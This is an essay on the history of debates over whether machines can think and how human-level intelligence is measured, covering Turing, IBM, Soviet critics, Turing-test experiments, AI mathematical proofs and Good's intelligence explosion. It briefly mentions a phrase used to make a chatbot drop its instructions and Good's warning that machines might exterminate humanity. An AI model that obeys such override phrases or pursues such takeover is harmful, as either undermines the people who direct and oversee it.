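A more respectable reason is that until about 1940, people had seen only machines that did narrow and mostly repetitive jobs. Turing quoted the novelist Dorothy Sayers, who had written that machines by nature do the same thing over and over. In 1950 he described someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for one small purpose, and who concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly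 to learn French.

Judging all machines by the few one has seen is like a child's belief that everybody speaks English, which a first trip to France will correct. Pride is harder to correct, because a proud person has a reason to explain away whatever a machine does. Turing called objections from pride and religious scruple "purely emotional", though he expected that building thinking machines would have some effect even on people who held them. He gave no evidence about how common each attitude was.

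### Builders against the headlines

Some of the firmest denials came from people who worked with computers. In the autumn of 1946 Lord Mountbatten, the wartime commander, told a meeting of radio engineers about an "electronic brain", and the newspapers took up the phrase. Hartree wrote to The Times to object that the term would make laymen suppose the machine could think for itself, when its designer and operator had to do all the thinking beforehand.

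The headlines continued, and Ensmenger (2010) lists several in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, including Time's "Can Man Build a Superman?" in 1950 and Collier's "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" a few years later. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) was the first popular book on electronic computers.

Berkeley meant his title literally, but he defined thinking broadly. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins* that Berkeley counted anything as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from Berkeley's instructions, with two light bulbs, some relays and two paper tape readers. By this definition ENIAC could certainly think, but so could the home-built machine, and nobody who worried about being replaced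 meant thinking in that sense.

Paul Armer ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960), which a widely read collection reprinted in 1963, he admitted that he and others who built and used computers had reacted to the "giant brain" stories by rushing to defend the human intellect, and he now thought they had overdone it. He wanted people who believed that machines would never think to tolerate research on the question, even if they kept that belief, because he believed that hostility was holding the research back.

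He complained about several kinds of bad argument. Some critics defined thinking as something only people do, which guarantees their conclusion without any evidence about machines. Others judged the computers of the day against the greatest human achievements. Few people could write a symphony as good as Beethoven's either, so a machine's failure to do so doesn't show that it lacks intelligence altogether.

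Armer blamed much of the reaction on computer manufacturers' exaggerated claims. Haigh and two other historians, quoted in *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors* (2018), agree that the press didn't create the hyperbole alone, because many of the pioneers also thought of computers as artificial brains. In his 1945 design for a stored-program computer, von Neumann compared its components to the neurons of higher animals, though Haigh notes that he avoided calling the machines brains.

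Hartree had been right about the machines of 1946, and by 1949 he accepted that later ones might learn. Armer was better placed than most people to see what had changed since then, because Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had developed their reasoning programs at RAND, where he worked.

### What IBM told its customers

IBM, the largest computer maker, had a commercial reason to play down what its machines could do. According to Ensmenger, it began a campaign in the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs. In 1957 it helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy's character installs a computer called EMERAC in a broadcasting company's reference library. The librarians suspect that he wants to replace them, but the machine turns out to have little intelligence. When a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew"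 instead of Corfu, it malfunctions, and someone repairs it with a hairpin.

IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., made the same point more solemnly in April 1960. *Man Vs. Machine* (2014) reprints his remark that computers would free people from menial thinking, but that only human beings could think "imaginatively and creatively in the fullest sense of these words".

By then IBM had become wary of its own research. Samuel's checkers program and a program that proved theorems in geometry had attracted a lot of publicity. Daniel Crevier writes in his 1993 history of artificial intelligence that shareholders asked Watson why the company was spending money on such frivolous matters, and that its marketing staff found the idea of "electronic brains" frightened customers. Around 1960 an internal report recommended that IBM end its broad support for the work. The company did so, and its salesmen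 spread the message that computers could do only what they were told.

This sales pitch restated Lovelace's objection, and the idea lasted. An anthology from the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1977) listed the belief that a computer is an "obedient intellectual slave" as a persistent and damaging myth.

It is unclear how much the reassurance had to do with jobs. Ensmenger writes that, outside a few occupations, computers in this period generally didn't put large numbers of people out of work. The resistance came mostly from managers, who were losing control over information to the new data-processing departments. They could object to a computer without having an opinion on whether it could think. The historian Charles Yood, interviewed by Penn State, agrees that senior executives feared for their authority, but thinks the image of the giant brain did even more to slow the use of computers.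 He cites 1950s cartoons, including one in which a boss tells an employee to stop thinking because the firm has an electronic brain for that.

People also had reasons other than vanity to dislike talk of thinking machines. Simos, Konstantis and colleagues argue in *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power* (2022) that even before electronic computers, portraying calculating machines as intelligent went together with portraying the people who worked with them as unskilled. Employers called these workers, many of them women, "attendants" or "operators". A woman who did difficult calculations could fairly resent being told that the machine was the clever one, though her resentment is not evidence about what later machines could do.

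Reassurance about computers could mix sound arguments with careless ones, as it did in the business magazine Fortune. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) wrote that people had three fears about computers: that they would cause unemployment, that they would make most people feel inferior, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. To ease the second fear, he relied mainly on Samuel, then a consultant to IBM's director of research. Samuel said that people would have to understand more and more in order to instruct better machines, and so would necessarily stay ahead of them. He doubted that anyone would build an artificial brain that acted independently, because too little was known about how the brain is connected.

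That was a serious difficulty. But Burck also estimated that the parts alone, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. He put the brain at roughly 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, so by his own figures the cells would cost $500 million and the connections about $10 billion. The published estimate was therefore about a hundred million times too high. Readers who already thought an artificial brain was absurd had little reason to check it.

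Burck also mentioned that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought imitating the brain was sacrilegious. The religious objection that Turing had addressed evidently still had supporters in 1964.

### The same quarrel in the Soviet Union

Armer visited Soviet computer centres in 1959 with a group of American specialists and reported that people there were divided in the same way. Slava Gerovitch tells the history in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002). In May 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed Time's cover story in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. He wrote that American capitalists dreamed of using obedient robots to replace class-conscious workers and soldiers who might refuse to fight for them. In 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were building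 computers for the military.

After Stalin's death, several leading mathematicians defended cybernetics, and by 1961 the authorities had embraced it. That April, Andrei Kolmogorov, perhaps the most distinguished of them, told a Moscow audience that he saw no limits in principle to a cybernetic account of life. Other Soviet writers still insisted that only human beings, as members of society, could think.

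Soviet critics also dismissed the idea, even though their state was officially atheist, which counts against any explanation that relies mainly on religion. They objected that the idea insulted the working class or contradicted Marxist philosophy. Christians and communists reached the same conclusion about machines from premises with almost nothing in common, so perhaps both started from the conclusion and found reasons for it afterward. But both groups might also have shared the experience Turing described, of living among machines that did one thing over and over.

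### Robert Lee's survey

Turing and Armer relied on their impressions of colleagues and newspapers. In May 1963 the sociologist Robert Lee, who studied public attitudes for IBM, organised 3,000 personal interviews with a cross-section of the American public. He described the results in Datamation's December 1966 issue, *the social implications of information processing*, and published a fuller analysis in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements that people tend to accept or reject together.

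Lee found two such groups. One presented computers as beneficial tools for business, science and the space programme. The other presented the computer as an awesome thinking machine, a sort of superbrain that works on its own and makes people feel inferior. Many people both admired computers as tools and found them disturbing. The two views were independent, so Lee could infer almost nothing about whether a person held one from whether they held the other.

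People were uneasy about machines thinking, not about jobs. Lee wrote that they were disturbed by a machine that could do what they had believed only the human mind could do, because it made man seem less unique and therefore less important. Lee's explanation is close to Turing's account of pride and is based on a large sample.

Lee's survey doesn't fit the "heads in the sand" objection so well. If Turing was right, people who found thinking machines dreadful should have denied that such machines were possible. In the survey, the uneasy people were the ones who believed that computers could think. Lee regarded this belief as a misconception and suspected that the computer industry's enthusiasm had encouraged it, as Armer had said. Among the general public, then, people who feared thinking machines seem to have tended to believe in them. But Lee didn't survey professors separately, and Turing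 made his claim most strongly about them.

Among college-educated people, those who had the least to do with computers felt the most unease, and those who used them directly felt almost none. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found much the same among about 60 users of a computer system at MIT, and concluded that the anxiety was temporary. Lee wasn't sure, because he thought people without technical training might react differently to programs that adapted to them and held conversations.

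Later surveys found other worries. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study from the early 1980s, reported much concern about unemployment, dehumanisation and the control computers might have over people's lives. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, gave 121 Illinois students ten statements about computers in each of ten areas of life. Scores for each area could run from 10, the most favourable, to 70, with 40 as neutral. The students averaged 34 for mathematics, 52 for counselling and a near-neutral 43 for thinking.

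Wagman suggested that professionals might resist computers because of injured pride, but he also offered two other explanations, that computers had been used longest for calculation and that customs change slowly. His results can't show which explanation is right, because he tested students rather than the doctors and counsellors whose pride was in question.

Both Lee and Wagman compared the computer to the discoveries of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, which had also offended human vanity. The comparison proves little, because people have resisted both true and false theories out of pride, and Freud included his own theory when he first drew up the list.

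### Accusing the other side

Even if pride explains why someone believes that machines can't think, the belief may be true. Jefferson could have been as vain as Turing supposed and still have been right about feeling. But the explanation does weaken the appeal to common opinion. If most educated people rejected thinking machines because the idea was unpleasant, their agreement was poor evidence that it was false. Turing needed this point in 1948, when nearly everyone disagreed with him, but it was not evidence that machines could think. He admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

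Sceptics made the same charge against the enthusiasts. Taube compared their reasoning to superstition, and Dreyfus compared it to alchemy. Others pointed to financial interests. The US Navy was funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, when it told reporters in 1958 that it expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Haigh writes that "artificial intelligence" began as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used partly to win support for their work. David Parnas, a software engineer, complains in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* of "purveyors" who apply the name to washing machines.

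In a 1973 review of artificial intelligence for the British government's research council, the mathematician James Lighthill mentioned the theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth. He remarked that, if it were true, building robots would be the ideal compensation. The report's substantial criticism, particularly of programs that broke down when the number of possibilities grew, did not depend on this remark. The report helped to end much of the funding for artificial intelligence in Britain.

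Disappointing experience with computers gave businesses a better reason for suspicion than vanity did. Ensmenger quotes a 1969 Fortune article reporting that firms were realizing they had been "oversold" by manufacturers, consultants and their own computer staff. Perhaps one in ten was using computers well for anything more demanding than clerical work. A manager whose computer couldn't plan his inventory had some reason to doubt the next promise, though he had learned more about salesmen and programmers than about what a computer could ever do. In 1983, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Newell and Simon's ambition to build machines with the full range of the human mind was as absurd as it had been twenty-five years earlier.

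Motives are also hard to establish. Samuel said that machines only follow orders, which is what his employer, IBM, wanted customers to believe. He probably believed it himself, since he said the same in 1981, long after he had left the company.

In 1950 Turing made a prediction that bears on his own diagnosis: by the end of the century, educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Better machines should change people's minds if they had doubted mainly because they had seen only simple ones, but if pride was the main reason, they should go on denying that machines can think, perhaps by redefining intelligence. Haigh gives some evidence of redefinition, noting that once computers could beat grandmasters, people agreed that chess didn't require intelligence.

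Opinion had not changed by 2000, but it has since changed considerably among people who use language models. Elon University's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind* (2025) asked 500 American users how the models compared with them. Of these, 49 per cent said the models were smarter than they were, including 26 per cent who said a lot smarter. Lee was right to doubt that familiarity would dispel the idea of a thinking machine, since these people talk to the models regularly.

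Specialists were more doubtful about a different question, whether scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine with broad, human-level ability. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. A researcher could give that answer and still be certain that some other method would work, whereas the people Turing complained of in 1948 thought that no method ever could.

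## What would count as matching human intelligence, and has it happened?

Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by anything like a Gallup poll, and he wanted a test that someone could carry out. Other people proposed other standards, from winning at chess to proving famous theorems, and machines had met several of them by December 2026. People still disagree about whether meeting them amounts to matching human intelligence, largely because they disagree about what the standards measure.

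### Turing's imitation game

Turing adapted his test from a game for three people. An interrogator in another room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, and most people now take the test to be about telling a machine from a human.

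The witnesses type their answers, so their looks and voices don't count, but the questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and takes fifteen seconds to find a checkmate in one move. The witness also takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't mention the mistake, but one like it could help a machine pass as human, because instant, correct answers would give it away.

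A machine can fail Turing's imitation game by outperforming people. Turing conceded that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and he called this objection to the game very strong. He replied that we need not worry about it if a machine plays the game well anyway. He therefore treated success as good evidence of intelligence and failure as only weak evidence against it.

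### Simon, Newell and Armer

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set standards by predicting, in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), that four things would happen within ten years. The paper grew out of a talk Simon gave in November 1957.

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
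| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996; AI systems proved far more important theorems in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Disputed; in the 1990s some listeners took pieces by David Cope's program for Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Did not happen |

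Chess took almost thirty years longer than Simon and Newell had predicted. Dreyfus used the missed deadlines effectively in his criticism, but a prediction that comes true late was wrong only about the date. None of the four predicted achievements would have shown that a machine matched human intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess. Simon and Newell came closer to a general standard elsewhere in the paper, where they wrote that in the "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

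In his 1960 paper on attitudes to intelligent machines, Paul Armer treated intelligence as a scale with many dimensions, on which a machine could be far ahead of people in one respect and far behind in another. He thought it was a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer about whether machines matched human intelligence, and that only research could show how far they would get. He also mentioned a discussant who would accept that machines could think only when a machine proved Fermat's last theorem. No person had proved it by 1960, so people would have failed the same test.

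If matching people on Armer's scale means being at least as good as they are in every dimension, a machine will be far ahead in most dimensions by the time it catches up in the last. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the term "savant", which the philosopher Susan Schneider uses for a machine that is superhuman at some things and well below people at others. Schneider used the idea to argue against the common assumption that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow skills to human level and then beyond it. If she is right, there may never be a time when machines are about as intelligent as people.

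### The moving bar

AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting a task as intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The complaint is partly fair, because someone who demands chess, then Go, then conversation, and dismisses each one once a machine can do it, probably wouldn't accept any achievement as evidence of intelligence.

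But the enthusiasts had also misjudged what a machine's success at chess would show. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. People who then decided that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed were learning from the result.

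Sceptics generalise from this and say that the early tests were poor proxies for intelligence. A person learns chess with the same brain he uses for everything else, so playing it well is some evidence about his other abilities. When engineers build a machine only for chess, its play does not provide that evidence. Similarly, when a school drills its pupils on last year's history paper, their marks no longer show how much history they know.

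This is a good reply as long as the sceptic can say what was wrong with the old test, apart from the fact that a machine passed it. Chess was clearly a flawed test, since engineers could replace judgement with an enormous search. It's harder to find such a flaw in a test that lets the interrogator ask about anything.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run Turing's test with GPT-4. In a public online version, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best instructions, while human witnesses did so in 66 per cent. In a later controlled experiment, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54 per cent for GPT-4 and 67 per cent for people. Each interrogator in that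 experiment talked to one witness at a time, so a trusting interrogator could judge every witness to be human.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the harder, three-party version of the test. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

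| Machine witness | Interrogators chose the machine as the human | Interrogators were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa 3.1, with a persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa 3.1, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000 interrogators would correctly tell machine from human no more than 70 per cent of the time. Four of the six machines met that threshold, about twenty-five years after his date. ELIZA missed it by only seven points, which suggests that the threshold was rather low. Turing's guess that a machine would need a billion binary digits of storage was also too small, since LLaMa 3.1 needs several thousand times as much.

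The persona made a great difference. The researchers told the models to act like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops, usually wrote fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much. A witness like this gives an interrogator little evidence to judge by. The median game had only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something bizarre or typed a well-known phrase for making a chatbot drop its instructions.

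Jones and Bergen thought simple tricks alone couldn't explain the models' success, because a model has to seem more human than the actual person it is up against. This isn't entirely convincing, since an interrogator who judges by style will choose whichever witness has the more human style, and the persona gave the model a human style. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they were much more likely to mention style, the flow of the conversation or personality than knowledge and reasoning. Yet verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it.

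The experiment fulfils Turing's 1950 forecast, but it was an easier test than the one he discussed with Newman in 1952. That test barred no questions, and Turing thought machines would need at least a hundred years to pass it. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and prizes for correct guesses, which would bring the experiment much closer to the 1952 test.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

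Armer's discussant wanted a famous theorem, and in November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis would have given him a better one than Fermat's. Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is built from the whole numbers and equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that these complex zeros all have a real part of exactly one half. If so, the prime numbers thin out very regularly, so that the number of primes below any limit stays close to a smooth estimate.

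In August 2026 Scientific American reported that Anthropic's model Claude had produced a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The magazine wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved a weaker form of it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he and Claude had found together.

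Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. People had written that statement before the proof, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report adding it to Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib groups certified the proof within a day, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement.

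Which partner did what matters for the argument. According to Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two insights from a much simpler problem and found the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". One difficulty was that an older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis depends on counting some points several times, and whole numbers offer nothing obvious to count in this way. The partners tried to imitate the effect with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the length of the chain should be about the square root of the number up to which one is counting, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

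*The Myth of Thinking Machines*, published by Daily Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that any intelligence associated with a calculator belongs to its users and inventors, and that "the digital is no different". This is a modern form of Samuel's position. It fits a calculator well, but it's hard to apply to a program that outpaced its user in mathematics he had not yet mastered.

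Other results came within two weeks. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent combine the numbers in a square table using formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that the permanent needs more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's size. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved linear operation on a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, and Claude constructed one that doesn't.

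### Solving and understanding

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to treating such problems as tests of AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called solving them a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. Tao had explained in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields.

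The Riemann proof shows that a problem can be solved before anyone fully understands the solution. Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage", as Business Standard reports in *Riemann puzzle*, and he published no readable explanation with it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited by the result but said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a remark that The Week reprints in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

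The medallists were writing about what people gain from mathematics, and they seem to be right about that, but it doesn't follow that the machine was unintelligent. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that other mathematicians took decades to prove and understand, and nobody considered him less intelligent for it. Cheng's comparison also doesn't support the belief that machines could never reach the summit.

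The weaker result from October seems roughly to fit the sceptical view that AI systems find proofs only by recombining familiar methods. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, found that it used many ideas people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, though, he thought the full proof used something "completely different", as Hindustan Times reports in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. In any case, human mathematicians make many of their discoveries by combining ideas that others had failed to put together.

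### Paid work

Proofs are weak evidence of a machine's other abilities. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests a much wider range by giving AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's. At first the best agent produced work at least as good as the professional's in only 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

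At 41.3 per cent, the agent can't yet replace the professionals, since a freelancer who failed at more than half of his jobs would soon lose his clients. But the index compares the agent with a different specialist in each field. An architect who also had to animate a product video and program a game would probably score much lower than 41 per cent. So the agent falls short of the professionals as a group, but it may well have a broader range than any one of them.

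### Chen and colleagues and their critics

Four San Diego academics used much the same comparison to argue in *Nature* that machines had already matched human intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual human has either.

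They then sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson summarises in the university's account of the essay. At the first level, a machine can hold an adequate conversation. At the second, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people do. The essay claims only that language models have reached the first two levels, and it appeared nine months before the Riemann proof.

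Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections, several of which Turing had already met. In 1950 he listed things people said a machine could never do, including having initiative, being the subject of its own thought and doing something really new. Critics now say that language models lack agency, have no sense of self and merely parrot their training data. Chen and colleagues answer the objection about agency by comparing a model to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. They argue that models can be intelligent without bodies, because we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also argue that models can be intelligent despite needing far more examples than a child does, because someone who takes ten years to master chess plays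 as well as someone who took one.

Some of these answers are too quick. Hawking learned about the physical world during an ordinary childhood, so his case shows that an intelligent person can lose the use of his body, but not whether a mind could develop without one. The chess comparison works for skills someone already has, but if intelligence includes learning unfamiliar things quickly, a slow learner is less intelligent. Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* noticed that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuses critics of bias towards humans when they mention human abilities that involve moving about in the world. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI.

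Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He revived an old example, a table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. Such a table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that we must also consider how a system produces its answers, and that we trust the same answers from a person because we know he produces them roughly as we do. He is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but his example does little to weaken behaviour as evidence of it. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so any machine we can build must use a more compact method than looking up replies. Nor could anyone put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the table before someone had found one.

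Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Marcus also published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which used to require reliable performance in unfamiliar situations as well as high test scores. In medical studies, for example, models still gave correct answers when researchers withheld information the models should have needed, but became unstable when the questions were changed slightly. In another experiment, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when there was little evidence, many of the people withheld judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

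They also dismissed the mathematical results of early 2026 as rapid recombination of existing techniques, and cited estimates that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. The November proofs and the rise in the Remote Labor Index are strong evidence against both arguments. The argument about reliability is stronger, since even the best agent's work is still worse than the professional's in most of the index's projects.

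Edward Feser (2026), a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, thinks no evidence of this kind could matter. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so they simulate intelligence as a stage conjuror simulates magic. In his view, improving the simulation makes it more convincing but brings it no closer to real intelligence.

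A proof produced by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, as any checker can confirm, whereas a conjuror only appears to cut an assistant in two. Feser could reply that the machine still doesn't understand what it has proved. Like Jefferson's demand for feeling, that claim is about what happens inside the machine, and Feser names no task that a machine will never be able to do.

### Present-day arguments for "never"

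Other critics do make claims about performance. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. They reason that engineers would have to model the system that produces human intelligence, which is a person's brain and nervous system in constant exchange with the world. That system keeps changing, and so do the rules by which its parts interact. They say no known mathematics can describe it well enough to predict its behavior, and a computer can run only what mathematics can describe.

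They may well be right about prediction. Turing himself observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. But a machine can match a person without predicting him. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year, yet their models can generate a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a conversational program only needs to say something a sensible person might say, not what a particular person would have said. Engineers don't need a model of the brain either, since Deep Blue's makers beat Kasparov without one.

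Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim. In *There Is No General AI* (2019), they argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine that could master the endless variety of human dialogue, and that no machine could pass the Turing test. They allowed that machines might manage conversation in very restricted settings. Six years later, interrogators who could ask whatever they liked judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in most of their games. The conversations lasted only five minutes, but the variety that was supposed to make the task impossible was present from the first question.

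Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), accept that human-level machines may be possible in principle but argue that nobody can make one by training it on human behaviour, because the computation would take too long. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has the best possible learning method and as many examples as she wants of situations and what people do in them. She must produce, within a practical amount of time, a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it needs to do only slightly better than choosing at random.

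Van Rooij and colleagues prove that if Dr Ingenia had a method that always succeeded, she could use it to quickly solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution. If that belief is correct, no such method exists. The time she needs grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that even a computer the size of the universe would soon be too small. They conclude that the AI systems people build this way are at best "decoys".

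Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist in Toronto, replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns designed to be as hard as possible to learn. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it may be much easier to learn than the hardest ones, just as Ashby's combination lock is easier to open when its dials click. Guerzhoy added that anyone repairing the proof must define "human-like" exactly and account for real learning systems favouring some patterns over others.

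Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour can't be among the cases that are too hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that writing is only a small part of what people do, but they would need a separate reason to think that the rest is harder to learn, because their theorem doesn't provide one.

The theorem also applies only to machines that copy people, so it doesn't cover a program like AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

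## How far beyond human ability machines could go

Turing told radio listeners in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", but he did not say by how much. Ashby thought human intellect was as limited as human muscle. If both were right, human limits do not bind machines, but machines might still stop only a little way past them. Good gave a reason to expect a much larger gap. He thought machines cleverer than people would take over the design of machines.

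### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would have to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

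Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how people might get that far. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He expected a machine equal to a baby to cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one equal to the baby Newton to cost only slightly more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He used "explosive development" to mean development far faster than any science had seen.

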